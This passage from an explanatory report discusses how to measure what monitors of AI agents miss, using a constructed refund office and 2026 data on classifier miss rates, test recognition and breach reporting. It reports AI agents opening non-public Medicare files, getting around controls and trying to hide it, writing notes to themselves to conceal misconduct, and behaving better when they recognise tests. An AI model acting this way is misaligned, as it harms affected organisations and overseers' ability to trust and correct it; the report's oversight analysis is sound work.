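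It can improve on this by sampling only decisions that the detector didn't flag, since any violation in that sample is one the detector missed. It can also examine more of the decisions that look risky, but it can't use the simple formula if it does. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) states that its analysis of a similar scheme requires auditors to choose at random, without using signs of risk, and failures to be independent of each other. A fault in the refund agents' model could easily break the second condition by causing dozens of wrong decisions in one week.

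The sample should consist of whole claims rather than single payments, because an examiner who draws only one $800 payment from the split $2,400 claim will find nothing wrong.

Examiners also miss violations. In *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (2026), human auditors missed 114 of 155 chances to identify a planted fault, or 74 percent. Sabotaged research is probably harder to read than a refund claim, but the office shouldn't assume that its own examiners find everything. If they found only half of the violations in the cases they reviewed, a sample of 300 with no violations found would be consistent with up to about 200 violations in the month, instead of 100.

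### Estimating from two separate reviews

Suppose the constructed office accepts late claims in cases of hardship, such as a serious illness. Deciding what counts as hardship takes judgment, so no program can list the claims that the agents wrongly refused. The office asks two reviewers to reread all of May's refused hardship claims without consulting each other. One finds 40 wrongful refusals and the other finds 30, and 24 of them are on both lists.

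The overlap shows how thorough the reviewers were. The second reviewer found 24 of the first reviewer's 40 cases, or 60 percent. If that reviewer also found 60 percent of all wrongful refusals, the 30 cases are 60 percent of the total, so the total is 50. In general, if the reviewers find a and b cases, with c in common, the estimate is

N = a × b / c.

Together they found 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 cases, so about 4 remain undetected. Because these numbers are small, the number undetected could be anywhere from none to about nine through chance alone.

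Biologists use the same method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Context Engineering* (2026) traces its use in software inspections and notes that the formula is undefined when the two lists share no entries. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) lists the three counts the method needs: defects that only the first inspector found, defects that only the second found, and defects that both found. It treats these counts as independent.

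The reviewers' findings must also be correct. If five of the six cases that only the second reviewer found turn out to be proper refusals, that reviewer's total falls to 25 and the estimate falls from 50 to about 42. Someone therefore has to confirm every case before the office applies the formula.

It is harder to make the two reviewers' findings independent than to make them correct. Suppose 20 more hardship claims were wrongly refused because the medical letter was in a language that neither reviewer reads. The reviewers' lists and the estimate of 50 would stay the same, but the true total would be 70, and 24 cases would be undetected instead of 4.

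An experiment by Anthropic shows how large this error can be, because the true total was known. Claude Code is the company's coding agent, and in its "auto mode" a classifier, itself an AI model, approves or blocks each action in place of the user. As Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes, each of 1,053 paid testers saw one permission request that had been swapped for a clearly dangerous command. The classifier judged the same commands. The published figures imply this table:

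| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Person blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Person allowed it | 800 | 110 |

People blocked 143 dangerous commands and the classifier blocked 937, including 137 that people also blocked. Somebody who knew only these counts would estimate a total of 143 × 937 / 137, or about 978 dangerous commands, and conclude that about 35 had escaped both, when the real number was 110. The estimate is too low because the commands that people caught were also easier for the classifier to catch. It blocked 96 percent of those, but only 88 percent of the ones people missed.

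The same dependence reduces the value of a second reviewer. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) measures that value as the chance that the second reviewer catches a fault given that the first one missed it. People in Anthropic's study caught 13.6 percent of all the dangerous commands, but only 6 (about 5 percent) of the 116 that the classifier allowed.

Two detectors are especially likely to miss the same violations if they read the same incomplete record. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies violations that depend on a fact the agent can't see. Two different models that read only the agent's transcript would both miss such a violation, because the transcript lacks that fact too. The office would do better to pair a reviewer who reads the claim file with one who calls the resident.

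Detectors with different specialities cause the opposite error. If one reviewer were good at spotting illness and the other at spotting unemployment, they would find fewer of the same cases, and the estimate would be too high. An overestimate is safer than an underestimate for an office that wants to know how much it might be missing.

### A miss rate that the designers chose

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) give a formula for the detection rate and claim that no action avoids their checkpoint. Their system supervises a simulated robot arm on a moving base. It checks each request before the robot acts, and a component called the watcher checks for violations while the robot is moving.

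The watcher has a sensitivity s for each type of environment, which is its chance of noticing a violation there. If a share w of the violations happens in environment i, the formula is

detection rate = Σ wᵢ × sᵢ.

Qin and colleagues used four environments in equal shares, with sensitivities of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so the formula gives an expected detection rate of 60 percent. In the simulation, the watcher detected 61.3 percent of violations and missed 38.7 percent. Qin and colleagues attribute the slightly higher rate to violations that last for several checks, which give the watcher more than one chance to detect them.

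This agreement is weak evidence for the formula, because the simulated watcher detects each violation at random, with a probability the designers chose. The 38.7 percent mostly reflects those settings. A refund office couldn't use the formula until it had measured its own detector's sensitivities, for instance by planting breaches.

The formula also failed at other settings. With every environment set to a sensitivity of 0.6, the same as the earlier average, the watcher detected 46.9 percent of violations. At a sensitivity of 1.0 it still missed 3.6 percent. The results by type of violation suggest why. The watcher detected 75.8 percent of failures to reach the intended end state, 73.5 percent of excess speeds and 50.3 percent of entries into forbidden zones, but only 24.8 percent of cases in which a person came too close. It ignores people unless the sensitivity is above 0.7. The formula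 treats every miss as random, so it doesn't account for violations that the watcher isn't set to detect.

Qin and colleagues' other proposition is that no request bypasses the pipeline. Their proof assumes that the robot accepts commands only from the pipeline, so it establishes little beyond that assumption. They also found no unapproved actions in the pipeline's logs, but a bypass wouldn't appear there.

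The pipeline can approve unauthorised actions even if the proposition is true. In the same simulation, it approved 17 of 507, or 3.4 percent.

### Error rates by type of rule

Studies from 2026 suggest that detectors' error rates depend heavily on what kind of rule they enforce.

Ordinary code is better than a language model at detecting violations of rules about the exact details of an action. *Claw-Eval* (2026) compared a model acting as judge with a set of checks that included fixed rules for safety. The model missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined checks had caught, or 44 percent, even though it could read the conversation, every tool call and the code of the checks. With the server's full logs as well, it still missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. It missed only 13 percent of robustness failures, which often left a visible error code. These rates leave out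 any violations that both methods missed.

Code can also raise false alarms if the rule is too rigid. *trajectory-judge* later added a rule about the order of tools that caught all 50 planted faults of one previously missed kind, with no false alarms on the clean test runs. But the rule also flagged 27 of 47 runs by real agents that had passed the study's own check. The clean runs evidently didn't include the harmless variations that real agents produce.

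Rules about permission are harder to judge, because the same action can be allowed or forbidden depending on who approved it. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) gave three models 24 pairs of cases that differed in authorisation. The models judged both cases correctly in 4, 20 and 23 of the pairs. A model that always answered "forbidden" would get half of the cases right but none of the pairs, so scoring by pair is the better test.

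In 15 of the 22 runs with false alarms in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026), the user had approved the recipient in free text, but the detector read only a formal list of approved recipients. The false alarms in the other seven came from ambiguous rules. The refund office would also get false alarms if officials sometimes approved payments by email instead of in the register.

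Model judges can be nearly useless for rules about meaning. *PROBE* (2026) compared a model's verdicts on four such policies with the consensus of human readers. Across 207 cases, the model missed only 4 violations but raised 121 false alarms. It flagged 77 percent of the cases, while people flagged 20 percent. These figures imply that about one in four of the model's flags was correct. The readers agreed with each other almost perfectly, so unclear rules didn't cause the model's errors.

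Model judges also have trouble with long tasks. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that they agreed well with people about which files a coding agent had read, whether it had damaged its environment and whether it had used up resources. They struggled to judge whether the agent had followed its instructions, which required tracking all of its actions through a long log.

These results favour using code for the refund office's grant rule and human review for its hardship claims. A model could still sort the hardship claims for the reviewers, as long as someone measures both kinds of error on the office's own cases.

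### When planted breaches are too easy

A miss rate depends on both the detector and the cases used to test it. Anthropic's auto mode, for example, has had very different miss rates on several sets of cases.

According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 8 to 30 percent. In the real cases it missed, the classifier usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission, an error that obvious planted attacks don't test for. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) as consent to overwrite the project's history.

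An outside test produced a far worse figure. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a study of 128 scenarios that varied how specific the user's request was and how much damage the action could do. Auto mode let through 115 of the 142 actions it should have blocked (81 percent). Some of them never reached the classifier, because auto mode approves some kinds of action automatically. The account is second-hand and the cases were deliberately difficult, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use, but it shows how much the measured rate depends on which cases are tested.

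Anthropic later hired Apollo Research, an AI safety company, to plant attacks in real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the rate in real use, since the attacks were artificial and more malicious than anything the agent would do unprompted. Among the attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed, which is better evidence of improvement than a retest on familiar cases.

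Zhao therefore lists transfer to a new deployment among the things a detector evaluation can't establish. The refund office can at least check its planted breaches against real ones. In the constructed example, suppose the detector flagged 297 of 300 planted breaches but only 50 of the 60 real ones that the auditor found in May by matching payments to grants. It missed 1 percent of the planted breaches and 17 percent of the real ones, so the planted ones were too easy to detect. The testers should study the ten missed payments and plant new breaches that resemble them.

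### When the rule is vague

Testers can plant a breach only if the rules define what counts as one. If the refund rules require only that agents treat hardship "sympathetically", testers can't be sure that a planted refusal breaks them, or that a detector has made a mistake by not flagging it.

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) found that the defects AI auditors miss often involve vague specifications. Auditors from three model families read 110 defective cases, with twenty readings in total, and 57 of the cases went unflagged in every reading. Raters judged that the written specification did not determine the right answer in 44 of those 57. The exact share is uncertain because a second way of rating the same cases gave a different result.

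A defect that the study counts as "never flagged" may have been missed by chance. If each reading has a 5 percent chance of catching a defect, twenty readings will all miss it 36 percent of the time. With forty readings from six model families, including some with an extra sentence in their instructions, the number of unflagged cases fell from 57 to 32. Using more, and more varied, readers therefore helped, but vague cases still made up about 78 percent of those that remained. For the refund office, rewriting a vague rule may reduce undetected breaches more than buying another detector would.

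### Models that recognise a test

Language models, like people, can work more carefully when they recognise that they are being tested. A detector made of ordinary code treats a planted payment like any other, but a detector that is a model may examine a staged-looking case more closely, which makes its measured miss rate too low. Similarly, if testers tempt the refund agents to break a rule to see how often they do, agents that recognise the test may behave better than they do in ordinary work.

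*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews studies of how models recognise and respond to tests. In 2025, Needham and colleagues found that models can often tell when they are being tested, and Chaudhary and colleagues found that this ability grows with a model's size. That year, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting the model's internal activity, they could make it behave during a test as it did with real users. An office that rents a model from a provider usually can't make such adjustments.

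Models that recognise a test don't always change their behaviour. In 2026, Knecht and colleagues found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, it has little effect on what they do. Nayan and colleagues found that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. So a test result may still be valid if the model remarks on the test. Even so, one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

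Many measurements rely on what a model writes. The scoring guide in *Value Leakage* (2026), for example, counts even a hedged remark such as "this might be a test" as awareness of being tested. A model that recognises a test but doesn't mention it would score as unaware.

The refund office could instead measure how easily a model recognises its planted cases. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how reliably a model recognises evaluations and how easy a particular evaluation is to recognise. If a model can tell the planted claims from real ones, the testers should rewrite the planted ones, perhaps by copying real claims and changing one detail.

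Another option is to avoid tests. *measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* searched 8,600 real transcripts of coding agents for misconduct, partly to avoid this problem. Real transcripts show how agents behave outside staged tests. But nobody knows in advance which transcripts contain misconduct, so the search can count what the detector found but not what it missed. The office needs evidence from both tests and real transcripts.

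### What false alarms cost

A detector that flagged every payment would have a miss rate of zero but would be useless, so the office has to decide how many false alarms it will accept in exchange for fewer misses.

Anthropic's classifier works in two stages, and Anthropic published error rates for each. The fast first stage missed 6.6 percent of the real unwanted actions and flagged 8.5 percent of harmless ones. With a slower second stage that re-examines whatever the first one flagged, false alarms fell to 0.4 percent, but misses rose to 17 percent. Applying these rates to the constructed office's 9,940 sound payments and 60 breaches, and allowing ten minutes to check each flag, gives the following:

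| | Fast stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Breaches flagged | 56 | 50 |
| Breaches missed | 4 | 10 |
| Sound payments flagged | 845 | 40 |
| Hours spent checking flags | 150 | 15 |

The fast stage finds six more breaches but takes 135 extra hours, or more than 20 hours for each additional breach. That might be worthwhile if the breaches were large thefts, but not if they were errors of a few dollars.

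The extra flags may also make the people who check them less careful. In Anthropic's experiment with the testers, people blocked about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. With the fast stage alone, 94 percent of the constructed office's flags would be false. If tired staff wrongly dismissed one in five of the real breaches among them, they would confirm 45, fewer than the 50 flagged by the detector that raises fewer flags overall.

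False alarms also accumulate when a detector checks every step of a task. *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps as 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the independent probability of a false alarm at each step. If p is 0.4 percent and a refund claim takes 20 steps, the detector will flag nearly 8 percent of claims that broke no rule.

The harm a false alarm does also depends on what happens after the flag. In Claude Code, the agent usually makes one more attempt, using a different approach. If the refund office holds every flagged payment until someone has checked it, a resident whose payment is wrongly flagged waits longer for money the city owes her. For small refunds, the office might let the payment go ahead and check the flag afterwards.

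## Checking that breaches are reported

The hypothetical refund office's third promise was that the city's head of internal audit would receive a report of each breach of the grant rule within 24 hours of the money leaving the account. Even a detector that caught every breach could not guarantee this on its own, because the report depends on people, queues and inboxes after the detector flags a breach, and any of them can fail.

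### From the event to the remedy

Suppose a refund agent pays $180 to the wrong resident and the detector flags the payment within minutes. Five more steps have to follow:

1. Someone judges the flag to be a breach. A flag means only that an action needs review, as OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* tells developers who use the company's own monitor. A tired reviewer may dismiss a real breach, or nobody may open the queue during a holiday.
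2. Someone sends a report to a person with the power to act. If it goes only to the team that runs the agents, it may stop there. A similar gap between teams at OpenAI preceded the Hugging Face incident.
3. That person receives it. The address may belong to someone who has left, or the inbox may get little attention.
4. The recipient stops the agents or recovers the money. A recipient who can only write to the department at fault can do neither.
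5. Someone tells the people harmed. The resident who was owed the $180 may be waiting for it while the log shows her claim as paid.

The detector's miss rate does not show whether these steps work, so the office has to time them separately. Each time should come from a different record-keeper: the bank for the payment, the detector for the flag, and internal audit, through its register, for the arrival of the report.

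### An unannounced drill

A drill tests the whole chain at once. In the constructed office, the city's outside auditor has the bank make a $180 payment that has no grant. The money goes to an account the city controls, so none is lost. The auditor goes directly to the bank because the checkpoint should refuse such an order. Neither the reviewers nor internal audit knows the date. Beforehand, the auditor leaves a sealed description of the payment with the city's lawyer, so that nobody can later count the test as a real breach or dismiss a real breach as a test. The claim about authorised payments has to exclude tests registered in this way.

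| Step | Time | Since the money left |
|---|---|---|
| The money leaves the account | Friday, 4:00 pm | 0 |
| The detector flags the payment | Friday, 4:20 pm | 20 min |
| A reviewer judges it a breach | Friday, 5:50 pm | 1 h 50 min |
| The reviewer emails a report | Friday, 6:05 pm | 2 h 5 min |
| Internal audit registers the report | Monday, 9:10 am | 65 h 10 min |
| Internal audit orders the agents to stop | Monday, 11:40 am | 67 h 40 min |
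| The office writes to the resident | Wednesday, 3:00 pm | 119 h |

The auditor reveals the test when internal audit orders a stop, before real residents lose a day's payments. A volunteer plays the resident who receives the letter.

The office missed its deadline by more than 41 hours. The report sat unread in an inbox for 63 of the first 65 hours, so the fastest possible detector would have saved only 20 minutes. Having someone on call at weekends would have prevented nearly all of the delay.

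The same drill on a Tuesday morning would have passed. Suppose the bank makes payments around the clock, reports always go out two hours after a payment, and internal audit reads them only from 9 am to 5 pm on weekdays. Any breach between 3 pm on Friday and 9 am on Sunday will then be reported late. That period covers 42 of the week's 168 hours, so a single drill at a random hour has a three in four chance of missing the fault. Ten drills at independent random hours would all miss it about 6 percent of the time. A tester who runs drills only during office hours will miss it unless one falls after 3 pm on a Friday.

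Staff who know that drills happen may mistake a real breach for a drill, so the office needs a rule that they treat every report as real until the auditor tells them otherwise.

### Telling silence from a dead channel

If internal audit receives no reports for a week, there may have been no breaches, or the email address may have stopped working. In an office with 60 breaches a month, a week without reports would be suspicious. In an office with one breach a year, the reporting channel could be broken for months without anyone noticing.

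The remedy is for the detector to send internal audit a positive statement every morning by the same route as its breach reports, since a message sent by another route wouldn't show that this one works. If the statement hasn't arrived by 9 am, someone in internal audit telephones.

The message also needs to contain information that a broken detector couldn't produce. Oswal and Cadeddu's component that showed a ready status while verifying nothing would have passed a check that tested only whether it was running. The refund office's message could give the number of payments the detector examined the day before, the number it flagged, and the serial number of the latest report. Internal audit could then compare the number examined with the bank's count. If the bank made 480 payments and the detector examined none, the detector has been reading an empty file. If the latest report is number 143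 and internal audit has received only 142 reports, one went missing on the way.

### Comparing alerts with reports

Drills are occasional, so the auditor also compares the month's internal alerts with the reports that arrived. In the earlier example, the detector flagged 50 of May's 60 breaches. Suppose it also flagged 40 sound payments, which the reviewers rightly dismissed. They also dismissed three real breaches, and the reports on two of the other 47 never arrived.

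| Stage | Breaches remaining |
|---|---|
| Found by matching payments to grants | 60 |
| Flagged by the detector | 50 |
| Judged to be breaches and reported | 47 |
| Entered in internal audit's register | 45 |
| Entered within 24 hours | 41 |

The office reported 41 of the 60 breaches as promised, or 68 percent. Nine of the 19 failures happened after the breach had been flagged, so better detection would not have prevented them. The auditor can find the three wrongly dismissed breaches only by rereading the dismissed flags, because comparing reports sent with reports received would reveal only the two that got lost.

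The comparison fails if someone can delete a flag before the auditor counts it. Numbering the flags and including the latest number in the morning message makes a deletion visible.

### Eighty-three days in Australia

Outsiders can time the reporting of one 2026 incident almost step by step. In June, OpenAI asked an unreleased model to research public spending on medicines, and the model opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The times below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* and are in eastern Australian time. Documents tabled in the Australian parliament give most of them.

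| Step | Date | Since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal | 19 June, 4–5 am | |
| OpenAI's security team has documented it | By 12 August | 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs the portal | 10 September, 2:42 am | 29 days |
| The agency's security staff find the email | 11 September, 2:12 pm | 35 hours 30 min |
| The agency takes the portal offline | 15 September, 6 pm | 4 days |
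| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 4 days |

The Australian government counts 84 days from the breach to the email, according to *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* (Tom's Hardware). That count uses the American date for the breach, 18 June, and the Australian date for the email. In a single time zone, the gap is just under 83 days. A one-day difference matters little here, but the refund office's deadline is only 24 hours, so its records need to use the same time zone.

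After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed billions of old training and evaluation runs and found the breach, which nobody at the agency had noticed. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing on 6 October that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email.

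Slow detection therefore accounts for about two thirds of the 83 days. The rest passed after OpenAI knew about the breach, and the company attributed this delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Meanwhile, on 1 September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister in person and the breach did not come up, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which cites Guardian Australia.

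OpenAI then sent its notice to a mailbox for members of the public who find security flaws. Staff checked the mailbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes. Kwon, quoted in KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, explained that people at the company saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. The email described a "security vulnerability" that a model had identified, so a reader could easily have mistaken news of a break-in for advice about a weak website. The agency rated the incident "low" in impact even after confirming the weakness, which may be why another four days passed before the prime minister's office knew.

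The month of checking didn't make the notice reliable either. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister on 18 September repeated this. Ten days later, OpenAI listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved, according to the extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI may have meant different things by "credentials" in the two statements. But if the first was wrong, the agency could have left exposed passwords unchanged because of it. An early notice with a date for the next update would have been more useful to the agency than a late one that seemed final.

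### What the firms had promised and how they replied

In August, OpenAI had no published deadline for disclosing misaligned behaviour by its agents. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers the flaws it reports to other organisations, and does not commit the company to strict timelines for publication. OpenAI promised rules on disclosing misaligned behaviour only in early September, after outside researchers revealed that its agents had written thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged it had not itself disclosed the episode.

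The rules followed on 16 September in OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sorts incidents into three tracks. OpenAI aims to publish the simplest cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within twelve, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those that affect outsiders, have no fixed timetable, although OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The six reports published that day did not include the Medicare breach, which Tom's Hardware suggests was on the track for complex cases.

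Two of the six reports, as relayed in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI*, give dates for both the incident and its discovery. OpenAI discovered a 15 May incident after ten days and published it 114 days after that. It discovered an 18 July incident after 22 days and published it 38 days after that. In both cases, OpenAI took longer to publish the incident than to discover it, the opposite of the Medicare case.

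After the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company told the inquiry it would now notify affected parties immediately, even with partial information, and that it was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. By then it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents. OpenAI also says its current monitoring would have caught the June activity and paged staff at once. As evidence, Kwon cited a later breach in New South Wales, which the company had reported to the state government within 48 hours. That is much faster than 83 days, but it is one case, and it happened while the company was under intense scrutiny.

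Other developers were slow too. Anthropic's disclosure of 30 July covered evaluations going back to April, so the earliest events were at least three months old. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* lists Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the firms that reported months afterwards. Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, was asked in October about Australian websites and said the company had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach. Google confirmed in September, only after a press report, that a test in May had led to breaches.

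These intervals aren't strictly comparable. The Medicare figure measures the time until the victim was first notified, while the Anthropic and Google figures measure the time until a public statement. A firm may tell a victim privately weeks before it tells the public, so anyone who promises to report breaches has to specify whether they mean notifying the victim or the public.

### What the law requires

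Three laws set deadlines for reporting incidents to the authorities, but they would have done little for Services Australia.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Little practical effect until the high-risk rules apply, from December 2027 |
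| California's SB 53 | A "critical safety incident" at a developer of the most powerful models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A critical safety incident, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report an incident to the national authority where it happened. The Medicare agent was an internal research model acting on an Australian website, so the article would probably not have applied to it even if every rule had been in force. The AI Act separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", a phrase that does not specify a number of days.

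SB 53 was the only one of the three that could have applied in practice when these incidents happened. It counts four kinds of event as critical safety incidents:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, the parameters that make it work, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage;
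- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

Nobody has reported a death or injury from the Medicare breach or from the Anthropic and Google tests, and the known facts don't suggest damage on that scale. The remaining ground for reporting is deception. Hugging Face is the most arguable case, because the agents got around OpenAI's controls and, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026), tried to hide what they had done. Lawyers would have to judge whether this materially increased a catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act covers none of the 2026 incidents because it had not taken effect.

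If the legal deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach, counting from 12 August, a 72-hour deadline would have expired on 15 August and a 15-day deadline on 27 August. OpenAI's email would have been 26 or 14 days late. All three deadlines run only from when the developer knows of the incident or has grounds to believe it happened, so the 54 days before 12 August would not have counted. The refund office's 24 hours, by contrast, run from the event. The legal deadlines are also for reporting to a public authority in Europe, California or New York, so a developer could meet them without telling the agency whose files its agent had opened.

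The Australian government announced on 10 November 2026 that it would legislate to require developers of the most advanced AI to report incidents rapidly. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a law firm's commentary, notes that the announcement contains no draft law, start date or threshold.

### When the party at fault writes the report

These duties all depend on the party that caused the breach reporting itself. Let R be what a report costs that party in penalties, reputation and delay, D what it will suffer if someone else reveals the breach, and p the chance that someone does. On narrow self-interest, silence is cheaper whenever

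p × D < R.

If p is 5 percent, reporting is in a firm's interest only if being found out would do it more than 20 times as much harm as reporting. For the Medicare breach, p was evidently low, and OpenAI reported anyway, so the formula doesn't predict what every firm will do. But it does show why nobody should rely on good character alone. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), in a statement of research priorities agreed at a meeting in Singapore, argue that better methods will not be enough without stronger incentives and accountability.

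A regulator can change any of the three quantities. Independent records and outside audits raise p, and penalties for concealment raise D. Lowering R is more controversial. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that Australia's parliamentary committee on AI recommends barring regulators from using certain compulsory reports to penalise the firms that made them. The argument for this is that a firm facing a fine for every honest report will investigate slowly and write vaguely. But a resident or agency that has suffered real harm may reasonably object if reporting protects the firm responsible. The committee answers that regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they find. That works only if they can obtain their own evidence, which would have been difficult in the Medicare case.

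A simpler option for the refund office is to have the detector send every raw flag to internal audit at the same time as to the reviewers. The reviewers work for the department that runs the agents, and each confirmed breach embarrasses that department. Sending the flags to both groups would stop anyone at fault from holding one back, but internal audit would also receive about 40 false alarms a month.

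### Reports from staff and from the AI

Employees often know of a breach before the firm is ready to admit it. OpenAI's framework lets any employee flag an incident. Its *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) gives staff a responsibility to speak up and counts subtle acts, such as isolating someone, as retaliation. SB 53 goes further for employees whose work concerns critical safety risks by forbidding developers to punish them for reporting certain dangers to the authorities. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

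Opponents of wider protection worry that an employee may see only part of the evidence, accuse a colleague wrongly, or reveal a weakness before its owner has repaired it. These are good reasons to send reports to a regulator or the affected organisation instead of the press, but they don't justify keeping every report inside the firm. At OpenAI, senior safety and alignment leaders decide whether a flagged incident needs further investigation, so an employee who disagrees with their decision needs another place to report the incident. The refund office could let its staff write to internal audit without telling their managers, and could include that route in its drills.

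It is harder to decide whether an AI system should report breaches. An agent is present for all its own actions and could send a report within seconds. In the Medicare case, OpenAI's records held the evidence for 54 days before anyone read it, and a message from the model at the time would have removed most of the delay.

An agent that emails a regulator on its own initiative is taking a protected action without a grant. It would break the promise of no silent AI authority to keep the promise of no undetected violations, and it might send a resident's medical letter along with its accusation. Someone could also plant text in a claim to make the agent accuse an innocent official. An agent that has broken a rule may also hide it. One of OpenAI's six reports concerns models that wrote summaries of their work so they could continue it later, with instructions to themselves to conceal mistakes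 or misconduct. According to Mediafax, OpenAI detected this in 2.15 percent of the summaries it monitored while training GPT-5.6 Sol, and in 0.27 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

A narrow permission avoids most of these problems. The refund office can give its agents standing permission to send a short message, with a claim number and no attachments, only to internal audit. Internal audit treats each message as a flag for a person to judge. It doesn't treat an agent's silence as evidence that no breach occurred, because an agent concealing a breach would also be silent.

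## Who does the checking and how long a result holds

The refund office's payment matching, planted breaches and drills are only as reliable as the person who runs them. That person needs access to the records and must be free to report a failure. Even a sound result applies only to the system as it was on the day of the test, and the office may install a new model a week later.

### Five kinds of checker

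Five parties could check the constructed refund office.

| Checker | What it can see | Whom it depends on | What it can compel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company that developed the agents | The agents' code and its own tests, but usually not the bank's list or the register of grants | Customers who want to hear that the product works | Only what its contract with the city provides |
| The office that operates them | Payments, grants, logs and staff, but perhaps not the model | Its own managers, who made the promise | Its own staff, and the developer as far as the contract allows |
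| A paid auditor | Whatever the client agrees to open | The client, who pays the fee and may hire it again | Nothing, but it can refuse a favourable conclusion or resign |
| A public body, such as a state auditor | Whatever the law entitles it to demand | The politicians who set its budget and powers | Records, answers and sometimes penalties, if the law provides for them |
| An outside researcher | Public material, and anything the office chooses to show | The office's permission, and a funder | Nothing, but the researcher can usually publish |

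The developer and the office can see the most, but they also have the most to lose from a failure. Their tests are still useful, especially when the developer or the office reports faults in its own work, as Son did with the six unchecked paths. A pass from either deserves more caution than a reported fault.

Outside researchers aren't fully independent if they rely on a company for access, even when they are unpaid. This was true of the researchers who examined OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face attack.

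The city can have the developer test the agents before each release and the office match payments to grants every month. The paid auditor can repeat the matching with a list that comes straight from the bank, and run the unannounced drills. The auditor's contract should let it report to the city council as well as to the office, because otherwise the office could withhold a bad result.

### What an assurance engagement offers

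Accountants already have a method for checking statements that aren't about a company's past finances. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, 2013) governs assurance engagements, in which a practitioner gathers evidence about a statement and issues a written conclusion meant to increase other people's confidence in it.

Before accepting the job, the practitioner must establish that the criteria are suitable, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. The report's users must have access to the criteria, and the practitioner must expect to be able to get the evidence. The bare promise of no silent AI authority would fail because it contains no criteria. The rewritten claim about May would pass if the bank and the department that keeps the register agree to hand over their records. If the office had counted a timeout as approval, the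 criteria would not be neutral, and the practitioner should object.

The standard has two levels of assurance. For reasonable assurance, the practitioner does enough work to reduce the risk of clearing a faulty statement to an "acceptably low level", then gives a positive opinion. For limited assurance, the practitioner accepts a higher risk and reports only whether they found anything suggesting that the statement is materially wrong. They may examine fewer items, rely more on questions to staff, and collect less outside evidence. The report must tell readers that this level of assurance is substantially lower.

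In the constructed office, 60 of May's 10,000 payments had no valid grant. A practitioner might word that finding as follows, next to the wording for a month with no known breaches:

| | Reasonable assurance | Limited assurance |
|---|---|---|
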